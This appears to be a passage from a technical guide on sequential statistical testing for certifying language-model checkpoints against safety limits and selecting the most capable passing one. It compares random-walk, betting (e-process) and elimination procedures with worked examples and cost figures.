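A developer may want to check a checkpoint against two limits at the same time, such as 5% for general release and 8% for vetted customers. The procedure runs a separate walk for each limit but uses the same real results for all of them. For each test, the computer draws one random number between 0 and 1, and the simulated candidate for a given limit fails if the number is at or below that limit. A simulated failure at 5% is therefore also a failure at 8%, so the walk for the looser limit is never above the walk for the stricter one. If the first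 correct "feasible" comes at 5%, the answer at 8% is also correct.

Because of this ordering, extra limits add few requests. Whatever the true failure rate, if the procedure is right about the loosest limit that the candidate clearly breaks and the strictest one that it clearly meets, it is right about all the others. The developer therefore halves the error allowance only once, whether a safety test has two limits or fifty. In the example, this raises *H* from 9 to 10 and D's average from about 710 requests to about 790.

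#### The measured savings

Kim and colleagues compared the walk with an earlier procedure for normal scores that uses batches, at eight failure rates from 1% to 50%, with θ = 1.2. The walk reached 95% accuracy at all eight rates, but the older procedure did so only with large batches, and it then needed 1.5 to 9.3 times as many tests. In a stock-control problem with 77 policies, two probabilities and 26 possible limits on each, the older procedure used about 4.7 million simulated years and the walk about 353,000. Checking a few widely spaced limits first and adding closer ones only where needed reduced this to about 116,000, although the researchers have no proof that this version keeps its guarantee.

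These savings are large, but they are measured against a method designed for a different kind of data. The simulated draws account for much of the testing the walk still requires. The developer knows the limit exactly, but the walk compares the candidate with a noisy simulation of it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the added randomness and accept it because it allows a simple random walk. A developer with only one limit per safety test can use the next method, which needs no simulated candidate.

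### Betting against an unsafe checkpoint

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, one request at a time, that the checkpoint will pass the safety test. The odds are fair if the checkpoint's failure rate is exactly 5% and unfavourable to the gambler if it is higher. If the checkpoint is unsafe, meaning its failure rate is 5% or more, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the checkpoint is safe.

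The gambler's wealth is an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, gives the usual definition. An e-process for a hypothesis starts at 1, never becomes negative, and, if the hypothesis is true, has an average value of at most 1 under every stopping rule. If an unsafe checkpoint could bring the gambler $20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average, which the definition rules out. In general, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α with an unsafe checkpoint is at most α. The developer can therefore check the wealth after every request and pass the checkpoint when the wealth reaches 1/α.

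For pass-or-fail data, the simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio, which Abraham Wald used for sequential testing in the 1940s. The developer picks a failure rate *a*, below the limit *h*, that it hopes to find. Each pass multiplies the wealth by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *h*), and each failure multiplies it by *a*/*h*. With *h* = 5% and *a* = 1.3%, D's true rate, the multipliers are 0.987/0.95 = 1.039 and 0.013/0.05 = 0.26. If the true failure rate is at the limit, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.95 × 1.039 + 0.05 × 0.26 = 1.

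For a single candidate and an error of 5%, the wealth has to reach 20. This takes 79 passes without a failure, compared with 59 in the fixed-size test that allows no failures. Each failure adds about 35 to the number of passes needed, instead of ending the test. For eight candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises the target to 8/0.05 = 160, which takes 133 passes without a failure.

The developer also needs a way to give up on bad checkpoints. Because the developer presumes a checkpoint is dangerous, it can abandon a test at any time without risking a false acceptance. If it gives up when the wealth falls to 1/100, it rejects D at most 1% of the time, by the same argument with the two hypotheses swapped. The table shows the average number of harmful requests under this rule, under the random walk and under the fixed-size test, which allows at most eight failures in 359 requests.

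| Checkpoint | True rate | Fixed size, stopped at the ninth failure | Random walk | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (each) | 0.5% | 360 | 440 | 160 |
| C | 1% | 360 | 580 | 210 |
| D | 1.3% | 360 | 710 | 250 |
| E | 2% | 340 | 1,300 | 400 |
| F | 3% | 280 | 1,280 | 470 |
| G | 6% | 150 | 260 | 110 |
| H | 10% | 90 | 120 | 50 |
| All eight | | 2,300 | 5,100 | 1,800 |

The betting test uses fewer requests in total than the fixed-size test and passes more of the feasible checkpoints. It passes E about 91% of the time and F about 34%, compared with 71% and 25% for the fixed-size test. The random walk uses the most requests of the three, partly because it has a stricter error guarantee, which covers false rejections and divides the error between the two safety tests. But even with the walk's error allowance, the betting test would need only about 285 requests for D, so the simulated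 draws must account for most of the difference.

The savings matter more for agent tasks, which cost $4 each. With a limit of 2% and a hoped-for rate of 0.5%, the betting test takes about 4,200 tasks, or $17,000, for all eight checkpoints. The fixed-size test takes about 5,900 tasks, or $23,500, even if the developer stops testing each checkpoint at its ninth failure. The developer can save more under either design by running the cheap requests first and giving agent tasks only to the checkpoints that pass.

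#### Choosing the bet

If F's true rate is 3%, the wealth from a bet on 1.3% slowly shrinks on average, and F passes only with some luck. A bet on 3% would certify F after about 1,040 requests on average. The fixed-size design in the last section needed roughly 1,500 requests to pass F 90% of the time.

The developer can also put 50 cents on each bet and add up the winnings, since a weighted average of e-processes is itself an e-process. Either bet alone then has to grow to 320 times its stake to bring the total to 160. D would take at most about 285 requests on average, and F at most about 1,180. The developer could instead update the bet after each result, using a failure rate estimated from the earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues found that such adaptive bets generally detected failures more often than fixed ones. The estimate has to stay below the limit, because a higher one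 would be a bet on failures, and an unsafe checkpoint could then make the wealth grow. With that restriction, the guarantee holds however inaccurate the estimate is, provided that it doesn't use the result being bet on.

The developer can also resume a betting test after stopping it. If a checkpoint's wealth is $90 when the budget runs out and the developer later finds money for another 200 requests, the test can continue from $90. With a fixed-size test, adding requests after an inconclusive result would inflate the error because it is a form of repeated checking. If a betting test goes badly, the developer can't restart it at $1, since this gives the checkpoint a second chance that the error allowance doesn't cover.

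#### What the bets assume

The gambler's odds are fair only if an unsafe checkpoint has at least a 5% chance of failing each request, whatever happened before. Requests that share a template break this condition. Suppose a checkpoint always fails on 5% of attack templates and never on the others, and the developer sends ten requests from each template in turn. The checkpoint then needs to pass only 14 templates to reach 133 passes in a row, which happens 49% of the time instead of the promised 0.6% or less. The developer can avoid this by using one request per template, or by treating all ten requests as a single test that fails if any request fails and setting the limit for that combined test.

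The order of the tests also matters. If easy requests come first, an unsafe checkpoint can pass before it reaches the hard ones, so the developer has to shuffle the requests. When many agent tasks run in parallel, the developer should count the results in the order in which the tasks started. Tasks that the model refuses may finish sooner than tasks in which it misbehaves, so counting results as they arrive would make the first few hundred look too safe.

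### Uses with language models

Several papers in 2026 applied e-processes to language models, mostly to estimate one model's score or to search for its weaknesses. *CELEUS* measures a model's error rate to a chosen precision when each answer is expensive to grade. It starts from a fixed pool of questions, predicts a score for each, and grades the questions where the prediction is likely to be most wrong. A correction for the unequal chances of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. The confidence interval is valid at every step, so the tester can stop once the interval is narrow enough. *CELEUS* reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer graded answers than the methods it was compared with. Using a small model of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict the scores of much larger ones gave a further gain of 10–23% over a version without predictions.

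That method is less suitable for rare failures. Its interval covers the error rate on the pool, and the researchers then widen it to cover the population the pool was drawn from. If the widening uses half of a 5% allowed chance that the interval is wrong, it adds 1.5 percentage points on each side for a pool of 10,000 questions and 4.7 points for a pool of 1,000. A 4.7-point margin would make it almost impossible to certify a failure rate below 5%, even if the model never failed. The guarantee also requires the model to be fixed before the pool is drawn, so a developer can't use questions that influenced the training of any candidate.

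Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' records to predict which questions a new model would get right, then compared several rules for picking the next question. On some of their synthetic datasets, random selection beat the adaptive rules. They attribute this to inaccurate predictions and to rules that give some questions a very small chance of selection, which forces the gambler to make small bets. A developer testing a new kind of attack has few relevant records, so it can reasonably pick requests at random.

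Zhou, Vossler and colleagues developed a framework for finding a model's weak spots. An auditor chooses each test case based on the earlier results and bets that some sizeable group of cases falls below a target accuracy. They tried it on a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes for 28 categories, and the pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category, against a target of 83%. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the test worked best when it combined adaptive bets with an allowance for the time the auditor needs to find a weakness. In a separate experiment with science questions, an auditor who knew the weakness in advance could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

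Such small numbers apply to finding a fault. Certifying that a checkpoint is within a limit is much harder and takes longer. The researchers prove that no valid test can usefully certify a pass before the auditor has used a search budget set in advance. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed flawed systems because they hadn't tested where the flaws were. Auditors also can't use the results of an adaptive search to estimate the overall failure rate, because they deliberately pick hard cases. A developer who wants to find faults and also estimate that rate needs a separate set of tests for each.

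### Relaxing the tolerance or dropping it

The triangular procedure sizes its boundaries for a candidate exactly one tolerance away from the limit, so candidates much further away take more tests than they need. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures* adds two checks with a larger tolerance, say 2ε, and runs them alongside the original one. The stricter check uses the limit *q* − ε, so its unacceptable zone still begins at *q* + ε. The looser check uses the limit *q* + ε, so its desirable zone still ends at *q* − ε. The procedure stops if a candidate passes the stricter check or fails the looser one. If the two checks disagree, testing continues until the check with the original tolerance reaches a decision.

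Since there are now two tolerances, each gets half the error allowance. In the example with eight candidates, this raises *h*² from 13.3 to 15.8, so a candidate that needs the original tolerance may take up to 1,579 tests instead of 1,334, an 18% increase. In exchange, the developer can decide clear cases faster.

A second version chooses the larger tolerance separately for each candidate. It uses some of the first-stage tests to estimate how far the candidate is from the limit, then leaves those tests out of the cumulative sum so that the guarantee still holds. The experiments had 99 candidates with four limits each, a tolerance of 0.02 and 20 first-stage tests. The candidates' distances from the limit rose in steps of 0.02 in the hard case and 0.5 in the easy case.

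| Procedure | Tests, hard case | Tests, easy case |
|---|---|---|
| Batur and Kim | 328,495 | 15,378 |
| Additional tolerance of 2ε | 223,273 | 8,824 |
| Additional tolerance of 3ε | 199,134 | 6,092 |
| Additional tolerance estimated for each candidate | 221,806 | 2,917 |

In the easy case, the version with estimation took about 29 tests per candidate, 20 of which were the first stage, so few more could be saved. But this version depends on a decent estimate. With only ten first-stage tests, it used 545,038 tests in the hard case, compared with 381,433 for the version with a fixed additional tolerance of 3ε. If all candidates are about one tolerance from the limit, neither version does much better than the original.

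Other procedures need no tolerance. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes one by Fan and colleagues for choosing the best candidate, which later researchers adapted to feasibility. The procedure relies on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random sum strays from its expected path. If a candidate is exactly at the limit, the amount its cumulative sum strays after *n* tests grows only slightly faster than the square root of *n*. If the candidate is even slightly off the limit, the sum grows in proportion to *n*. The sum for any candidate not exactly at the limit will therefore eventually cross a boundary that grows at a rate between these two, such as √([*c* + log(*n* + 1)](*n* + 1)), where the constant *c* controls the chance of an error.

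In *Chance-constrained selection of the best*, Zhong, Zhao and colleagues develop a procedure for choosing the best candidate subject to limits on probabilities, without requiring a tolerance. *Bonferroni-Free and Indifference-Zone-Flexible Sequential Elimination Procedures for Ranking and Selection* describes tests for choosing the best candidate that allow continuous monitoring and work with or without a tolerance.

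Without a tolerance, the developer no longer has to accept mistakes near the limit, but the number of tests has no useful bound. Halving the distance to the limit takes at least four times as many tests, and a candidate exactly at the limit may never finish. According to *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures*, tolerance-free procedures tend to need fewer tests when candidates are far from their limits but can need many more when they are close, and a few close candidates can account for most of the testing. Capable checkpoints are often close to their safety limits, so a tolerance is worth having for most developers. A betting test with adaptive bets has the same strengths and weaknesses as these procedures, but a developer who presumes checkpoints are dangerous can stop testing one that is taking too long.

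### Candidates that arrive during testing

Training often continues while the first checkpoints are being tested, and a new fine-tune may arrive after a week. The procedures of Batur and Kim and of Kim and colleagues both calculate β from the number of candidates, so their guarantees apply only to a list that is fixed at the start. The same is true of Holm's procedure, which ranks the p-values of all candidates together. If the developer adds a ninth candidate at the same level as the original eight, the total error rises from 5% to about 5.6%. That increase is small, but a developer that keeps adding candidates will eventually pass an unsafe one.

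The simplest solution is to calculate β for the largest number of candidates that might arrive. With the random walk, this can require no extra testing because *H* is a whole number. At θ = 2, eight checkpoints need an *H* of 9, which is also enough for up to 13 independently tested candidates, or 12 if they share requests. For the triangular procedure, planning for 12 candidates instead of eight raises *h*² from 13.3 to 14.7 and the cap on testing by about 11%. Kim and colleagues similarly advise developers who might add a second limit later to set the error allowance as if there were already more than one.

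If the developer can't name a maximum, it can divide the error into shares that total at most 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use weights of this kind to spread a bet over all the times at which a weakness might appear. The developer might similarly give the original eight checkpoints 0.5% each and reserve the remaining 1% for later ones. The first later checkpoint would get 0.5%, the next 0.25%, the next 0.125% and so on, so the reserve would never run out.

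| Candidate | Error share | Wealth needed to pass | Passes needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight, no reserve | 0.625% | 160 | 133 |
| Original eight, with reserve | 0.5% | 200 | 139 |
| First newcomer | 0.5% | 200 | 139 |
| Second newcomer | 0.25% | 400 | 157 |
| Third newcomer | 0.125% | 800 | 175 |

With the reserve, each original checkpoint needs six more requests in the best case, and even the third newcomer needs only about a quarter more than an original. Betting tests suit this arrangement because each candidate's wealth depends only on its own results, so adding a newcomer doesn't change the tests already under way. However, the developer must set a newcomer's share before seeing any of its results.

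Later checkpoints from the same run may not need an error share set aside for them. Under the fixed-sequence method from the last section, the developer can add each new checkpoint to the end of the queue, and the guarantee holds however long the queue becomes. Each test uses the full 5%, so the wealth only has to reach 20, and D would pass after about 150 requests on average. But once a checkpoint fails, the developer can't use the queue to test any more, and any checkpoint produced afterwards needs an error share that the developer set aside at the start.

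A new candidate created in response to test results needs fresh tests. If G fails and the developer trains a new version on the requests that G complied with, the new version will probably refuse those requests whether or not it is safer in general. Reusing them would break the condition that an unsafe candidate has at least a 5% chance of failing the next request. No error share can correct for this, so the developer should hide some attack templates from the people who do the retraining.

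## Choosing the most capable candidate that passes

After the safety tests, the developer wants to release the most capable checkpoint that passed. The simplest rule is to give each of these checkpoints the same number of tasks and choose the one with the highest score. Suppose E and F have both passed and attempt the same 1,000 tasks. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. F's true lead is one point, so E would score higher about a quarter of the time. The developer would also waste tasks on A, which is 15 points behind F and could have been dropped much sooner.

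### Eliminating the weaker candidates

In 2001, Kim and Nelson published a procedure that drops weak candidates as the results arrive. The developer first chooses a capability tolerance δ, the smallest difference in task success worth detecting. Hong, Luo and Nelson (2015), who use the procedure in *Chance Constrained Selection of the Best*, set out the steps:

1. Give every candidate the same *n*₀ tasks. For each pair of candidates, calculate *S*², the sample variance of the difference between their results on the same task.
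2. After *r* tasks each, calculate a margin for each pair: *W* = *h*²*S*²/(2δ*r*) − δ/2, or zero if this is negative.
3. Drop any candidate whose average score trails a surviving rival's by more than their margin.
4. If more than one candidate is left, give each survivor another task and return to step 2.

The constant *h*² depends on β, the error allowed for one comparison:

*h*² = (*n*₀ − 1)[(2β)^(−2/(*n*₀ − 1)) − 1].

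With a large first stage, *h*² is close to −2 ln(2β). A modest increase in *h*² therefore reduces the error a great deal.

We can compare E and F with a tolerance of two points, using the first stage of 1,259 tasks and β = 0.556% from the safety tests below. Here *S*² is about 0.229 and *h*² is 9.03. After the first stage, a checkpoint drops out if it trails the other by more than 3.1 points. The margin shrinks to 1.6 points after 2,000 tasks and 0.7 after 3,000. It reaches zero after about 5,170, when whichever checkpoint is behind drops out. Hong and Nelson (2005) draw the shrinking margin as a triangle, the shape Batur and Kim's safety procedure also uses.

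Halving the tolerance to one point quadruples the maximum to about 20,700 tasks. As in Batur and Kim's procedure, a small first stage also requires more tasks later. With 20 first-stage tasks instead of 1,259, *h*² would be 11.5 and the maximum would be 27% higher.

If the best candidate leads every other by at least δ, the procedure selects it with probability at least 1 − α. The developer doesn't know whether the candidates are that far apart, so it would prefer a guarantee that the winner is within δ of the best whatever the gaps between them. *Review on Ranking and Selection* calls this "good selection" and cites counterexamples in which a procedure keeps the first guarantee but not the second. Hong, Luo and Nelson state a good-selection result for their own procedure, but their argument seems to leave a gap. With a tolerance of two points, E might eliminate F by luck, and D might then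 eliminate E. These two unlikely results would produce a bad selection, because D is three points behind F. The proof limits the chance that D would beat F directly, but in this case F is no longer there to eliminate D.

The proof also assumes normally distributed scores, but each task either succeeds or fails. With more than a thousand tasks per candidate, the averages are close enough to normal for the guarantee to hold approximately. Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2024) point to Bernoulli selection, a family of procedures for finding the option with the highest probability of success.

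### Combining the two halves

*Fully sequential procedures for comparing constrained systems via simulation* (Andradóttir and Kim, 2010) describes two ways to combine elimination with safety checks. The first procedure finishes the safety checks and then compares the candidates that passed. The second does both at the same time. If F moves far enough ahead of E while F's safety is still undecided, the second procedure records that F is better but keeps testing E. It drops E once F passes, even if E's safety is still undecided.

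Andradóttir and Kim found that neither approach was always better. Running the safety checks and capability comparisons together saves tests when many candidates are safe but weak. Finishing the safety checks first gives the developer a list of every checkpoint that passed, which is useful if the chosen one later fails a confirmation test.

#### The reuse problem

One run of a factory simulation gives both the cost and the waiting time. Likewise, one run of an agent task can show both whether a checkpoint completed the task and whether it did anything unauthorised. The developer can therefore reuse capability results from the safety phase when comparing checkpoints, but this can bias the capability scores if the number of safety tests depended on their results.

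For example, a checkpoint that refuses a task neither completes it nor does anything unauthorised. A run of refusals can end a sequential safety test early and leave the checkpoint with an unusually low capability score. Healey (2010), in the doctoral thesis *Advances in Ranking and Selection*, measured the effect on a simulated candidate with a true capability score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In runs where the safety check ended after 70 tests, the average capability score depended on its correlation with the measure of harm:

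| Correlation between capability and harm | Average capability score when the check ended |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.53 |
| −0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.55 |

A comparison that starts from these averages starts in the wrong place, and Kim and Nelson's proof doesn't allow for that.

Language-model developers can often avoid the problem. Harmful requests produce no capability scores, so the number of requests doesn't affect the comparison. For agent tasks, the developer can discard the old capability scores and run new tasks. Repeating a first stage of 1,259 tasks at $4 each would cost about $5,000 for each checkpoint that passed.

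#### Which procedures have proofs

Researchers disagree about whether Andradóttir and Kim's two procedures have guarantees. Andradóttir and Kim claim guarantees for both in their abstract, but Hong, Luo and Nelson write that neither has one. Healey credits Andradóttir and Kim with a proof for the simultaneous procedure but calls the other heuristic, meaning that it works in experiments but has no proof.

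Most of the disagreement disappears if "one after the other" refers to two procedures, one that reuses the capability scores and one that starts again. In *Finding the Best in the Presence of a Stochastic Constraint* (2005), Andradóttir, Goldsman and Kim had no proof for the version that reuses scores. It divides the comparison error among the candidates that pass, and they reported that dividing it among all the candidates would make the procedure valid. Zhou and colleagues later named both the division among passing candidates and the reuse of scores as obstacles to a proof, so changing the division alone was probably not enough. They prove the guarantee for a version that starts again. Hong, Luo and Nelson mention that Andradóttir and Kim also had a version that starts again, presumably the one their abstract refers to.

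For the simultaneous procedure, the evidence favours Andradóttir and Kim. Hong, Luo and Nelson identify no specific flaw, and Zhou and colleagues prove a more general version that allows several sets of limits. Reuse is harmless here because every comparison starts from the same first stage and continues task by task. If each comparison ran to its end, whatever the safety tests found, the best candidate would have at most a β chance of losing it, and the proof adds up these chances.

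### Pausing candidates that are behind

The simultaneous procedure keeps testing E while it waits to learn whether F is safe. *Efficient comparison of constrained systems using dormancy* (Healey, Andradóttir and Kim, 2013) pauses testing of E instead. E is eliminated if F passes, and testing of E resumes if F fails or is eliminated by another candidate that has passed.

E then has fewer results than the candidates that kept going. Healey's thesis gives three ways to handle this:

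- **Recall** stores every result in order and compares two candidates only on the number of tests that both have completed.
- **Catch-up** tests the returning candidate until it has as many results as its rivals before comparing it again.
- **Averages** rescales the totals and compares candidates with unequal numbers of tests.

Only recall is proven to have the simultaneous procedure's guarantee, because it makes the same decisions from the same data as that procedure would. Catch-up and averages were meant to save computer memory, which is not a concern when each result is a yes or a no that cost $4 to obtain. A model developer should therefore use recall.

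The savings depend on whether checking safety or comparing capability is harder. Healey tried 101 candidates that were all safe, with noisy safety scores and much less noisy capability scores. Checking safety first took an average of 79,357 tests, compared with 24,800 for the simultaneous procedure and 6,487 for dormancy with recall. When comparing capability was harder, the procedures differed by no more than 1%.

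Dormancy works best when the most capable candidates turn out to be safe. In the eight-checkpoint example, G and H have the highest task success but break both limits. They could make F and E dormant and then fail their own safety tests, so the developer would have to resume testing F and E. This wastes no tests, but it takes longer than testing all the checkpoints in parallel.

### Fixing the size of the first stage

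Hong, Luo and Nelson solve the reuse problem by fixing the number of safety tests in advance. They use fixed-size binomial tests like those described earlier and drop a candidate as soon as it exceeds the maximum number of failures. Every candidate that passes has taken exactly *n*₀ tests, and those tests also serve as the first stage of Kim and Nelson's procedure.

Passing can still be related to capability, so the scores of the candidates that pass may be biased, but the proof doesn't need unbiased scores. Because *n*₀ is fixed, the comparison between any two candidates is defined whether or not they passed. The proof adds the chance of a mistake in the safety tests to the chance that the best candidate loses one of these comparisons. If the number of tests were random, the safety results would affect when the comparison begins, and Kim and Nelson's error bound would no longer apply.

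The guarantee for the safety tests requires only independent yes-or-no outcomes, so it holds even when failures are rare. Andradóttir and Kim's procedures assume normally distributed safety scores. In a test with five candidates and a 10% limit on failures, their procedure that checks safety first picked the right candidate 74.6% of the time, against a target of 95%. Grouping the results into batches of ten raised this to 96.3%, with about 29,000 tests. The batched simultaneous procedure was right 94.6% of the time with 25,900 tests, and Hong, Luo and Nelson's was right 95.0% of the time with 25,200.

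The table compares the combined procedures. Each is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − α, to select the best candidate that meets the safety limits, provided that this candidate is desirable on every safety test and leads every other feasible candidate by at least δ.

| Procedure | Proof | Safety scores | Can a correct choice exceed the safety limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first, reusing scores | No | Normal | By up to one tolerance |
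| Safety first, then starting again | Yes | Normal | By up to one tolerance |
| Simultaneous | Yes | Normal | By up to one tolerance |
| Dormancy with recall | Yes | Normal | By up to one tolerance |
| Dormancy with catch-up or averages | No | Normal | By up to one tolerance |
| Hong, Luo and Nelson | Yes | Yes or no | No |

The last column matters most for a release decision. With any of the first five procedures, the developer has to lower the working limit so that the whole tolerance lies below the real limit. Hong, Luo and Nelson's procedure already places the whole tolerance below the real limit.

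### Dividing the total error

The developer has to divide the total error α, here 5%, among all the decisions that could go wrong. With *m* limits and *k* candidates, Batur and Kim's feasibility procedure gives each decision about α/(*mk*). Hong, Luo and Nelson show that a developer who only wants the best candidate can use α/(*m* + *k* − 1).

Let *b* be the best desirable candidate, and give every decision the same error β. The selection can go wrong in three ways:

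- *b* fails one of its *m* safety tests, which has a probability of at most *m*β.
- An infeasible candidate passes. This has a probability of at most β for each such candidate, because it would have to pass the test for a limit that it breaks.
- A feasible rival eliminates *b*, which has a probability of at most β for each rival.

Each of the other *k* − 1 candidates is either infeasible or feasible, so it can cause only one of the last two errors. The total is therefore at most *m*β + (*k* − 1)β, and setting this equal to α gives β = α/(*m* + *k* − 1).

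This method needs fewer shares because it ignores harmless mistakes. If the safety tests wrongly reject C, the outcome is the same, because the developer would not have released C anyway. Batur and Kim need more shares because they aim to classify every candidate correctly, and their total doesn't include capability comparisons.

With eight checkpoints and two limits, the additive rule uses nine shares of 0.556% instead of 16 shares of 0.313%. That is one more share than the fixed-size tests needed to control only false acceptances. With 100 candidates and ten limits, it uses 109 shares instead of 1,000. As with the Bonferroni correction, test sizes change much less than the shares do. For the 2% limit on unauthorised actions, each checkpoint needs 1,259 tasks with nine shares and about 1,515 with 16. Using 109 shares instead of 1,000 makes the tests about 27% smaller.

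### When no candidate is feasible

Hong, Luo and Nelson's theorem assumes that a desirable candidate exists. If all eight checkpoints are infeasible, the theorem doesn't apply, but the bound on false acceptances still does. Each checkpoint has at most a 0.556% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most eight times that, or 4.4%. The procedure therefore correctly releases nothing at least 95.6% of the time.

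In a third case, some candidates are feasible but none is desirable. If the developer had only F, G and H, releasing F would be right, but F is too close to the limits for the tests to pass it reliably. The procedure may well reject all three, which isn't an error under its guarantee. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, selecting a candidate slightly above the limit would also be correct here. A developer should therefore read "no feasible candidate" as "no candidate was shown to be safe enough", and check how close each one came before deciding whether to retrain or test more.

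### Using the same test items

The figures for E and F assume that both are tested on the same tasks, so the effect of task difficulty partly cancels out. With independent tasks, *S*² would be about 0.458 instead of 0.229, and the maximum number of tasks at a two-point tolerance would double to about 10,300.

The safety tests compare each candidate with a fixed limit, so the difficulty of the shared items does not cancel out. A batch of unusually easy requests makes all eight checkpoints look safer, which makes mistakes more likely to occur together. The error bound still holds because it adds up the separate chances of a mistake, as the Bonferroni correction does.

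If the candidates are independent, the developer can multiply their probabilities of a correct decision instead of adding their error probabilities. In Zhou and colleagues' simultaneous procedure, with one set of limits and equal error shares β, the eight checkpoints require (1 − β)⁷ − 2β = 0.95, which gives β = 0.563%. With shared items, their formula gives 0.556%, the same as Hong, Luo and Nelson's. This smaller share increases the number of comparison tasks by about 0.3%, but the cancellation from sharing items halves that number, so sharing is worthwhile.

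The benefit depends on comparing candidates on the same tasks. If E has answered 1,000 tasks and F has answered 1,600, the variation in F's extra 600 results doesn't cancel, because E has no results on those tasks. Healey warns that shared randomness can lower the probability of a correct selection in some constrained procedures. The original proofs for the simultaneous procedure and for dormancy assume independent candidates, but Zhou and colleagues' version of the simultaneous procedure also covers shared items.

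### The choice between D, E and F

The developer can now complete the example with Hong, Luo and Nelson's procedure. D's failure rates of 1.3% and 0.5% again mark the edge of the desirable zone. With nine error shares, the developer tests each checkpoint on 527 harmful requests and 1,259 agent tasks. A checkpoint passes if it has at most 14 failures on the requests and at most 13 unauthorised actions on the tasks. The agent tasks also measure task success. D passes both tests 99% of the time, E 87% and F 24%, while G and H almost never pass.

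The next table gives the approximate chance that the developer releases each checkpoint under three capability tolerances. It assumes independent safety results and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints' task results. The last two columns cover only the tasks needed after the first stage.

| Tolerance | D (62%) | E (64%) | F (65%) | Extra tasks | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 66% | 24% | 8,000 | $32,000 |
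| 2 points | 10% | 68% | 22% | 1,600 | $6,000 |
| 3 points | 12% | 68% | 20% | 300 | $1,000 |

The developer usually releases E, whatever the tolerance. Average task success is about 64.0% with a tolerance of one or two points and 63.9% with three. A one-point tolerance costs about $31,000 more than a three-point one and raises average task success by about a tenth of a point.

All three outcomes satisfy the guarantee, which is weaker than it may sound because it measures capability against D, the best *desirable* candidate. The developer can count only on task success within one tolerance of 62%. Hong, Luo and Nelson saw the same effect in an experiment where the best candidate was feasible but only halfway into the tolerance zone. With equal variances, their procedure chose that candidate 45% of the time and the best desirable candidate 53% of the time, and they counted both as good selections.

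Caution lowers task success by about one point compared with always releasing F. Almost all of this loss comes from the safety tests, which reject F about three times in four, so larger safety tests can recover it but a more precise capability comparison can't. The design mentioned earlier that passes F 90% of the time on each test would add about $33,000 to the cost of the first stage. F would then pass both tests about 81% of the time, and with a two-point tolerance average task success would rise to about 64.7%. For about the same money as the one-point tolerance, the developer would recover most of the lost capability without relaxing either safety limit.

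## Dividing a fixed budget among candidates and tests

The procedures so far start from an allowed error and run as many tests as it requires. Often, though, developers have a fixed amount of money or time before release and want to make as few mistakes as possible within it. The simplest plan gives every checkpoint the same number of tests, but this uses most of the budget on checkpoints that are already clearly safe or unsafe. Checkpoint A, which helps with 0.5% of harmful requests, is clearly below the 5% limit after a few dozen tests, while G, which helps with 6%, is still in doubt after several hundred.

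### How fast the chance of a mistake falls

Suppose the developer passes a checkpoint if its measured failure rate is at most the limit *h*. A checkpoint with a lower true rate *p* is misjudged only if chance pushes its measured rate above *h*. In *n* tests, the likeliest way for this to happen is to have just over *nh* failures. By the binomial formula, the probability of *nh* failures is C(*n*, *nh*) *p*^(*nh*) (1 − *p*)^(*n*(1 − *h*)). For large *n*, this shrinks roughly as

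exp(−*n* × KL(*h*, *p*)), where KL(*h*, *p*) = *h* ln(*h*/*p*) + (1 − *h*) ln((1 − *h*)/(1 − *p*)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how hard it is for a source with rate *p* to produce data that look like rate *h*. The same formula covers an unsafe checkpoint that looks safe. This result belongs to large-deviations theory, the study of how quickly rare events become rarer as data accumulate. The formula gives how fast the probability of a misjudgment falls, but not the probability itself. For F and 200 requests it gives 32%, while the exact chance of misjudging F is 4%.

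Among several checkpoints, the one whose error falls most slowly as tests are added soon accounts for most of the total error. The developer should therefore shift tests to it until *n* × KL is equal for all checkpoints, so that each gets a number of tests proportional to 1/KL. At a 5% limit, a checkpoint with a 3% failure rate needs about seven times as many tests as one at 1% and three times as many as one at 10%. The table divides the 2,872 harmful requests from the earlier fixed-size design by this rule.

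| Checkpoint | True rate | KL per request | Requests, equal split | Misjudged | Requests, split by 1/KL | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (each) | 0.5% | 0.071 | 359 | under 0.1% | 28 | 0.9% |
| C | 1% | 0.041 | 359 | under 0.1% | 48 | 1.2% |
| D | 1.3% | 0.031 | 359 | under 0.1% | 64 | 1.0% |
| E | 2% | 0.016 | 359 | under 0.1% | 122 | 1.2% |
| F | 3% | 0.0057 | 359 | 2.5% | 345 | 1.8% |
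| G | 6% | 0.0009 | 359 | 19% | 2,118 | 2.2% |
| H | 10% | 0.017 | 359 | under 0.1% | 119 | 1.7% |

If the results are independent, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 21% to 10% for the same money.

However, the rule gives G three quarters of the requests, and it would give all of them to a checkpoint exactly at the limit, where KL is zero. It also treats wrongly passing G and wrongly rejecting F as equally bad. A developer that presumes checkpoints are dangerous doesn't need to find out whether G is slightly above or below the limit. It can reject G once it is clear that G won't be certified, and use the remaining requests on F.

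### Choosing the best feasible checkpoint

Sorting every checkpoint correctly is more than the developer needs if it will release only one. Hunter and Pasupathy (2013), in *Optimal Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets*, work out the best split when the goal is to pick the most capable feasible candidate. There are four ways to pick wrongly, each with its own rate of decline:

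- The best feasible candidate *b* appears to break a limit. The rate is *n*_b × KL for the limit it is most likely to appear to break.
- A feasible but less capable candidate *i* scores higher than *b*. If the scores are roughly normal, the rate is δ²/(2(σ_b²/*n*_b + σ_i²/*n*_i)), where δ is the true gap in capability.
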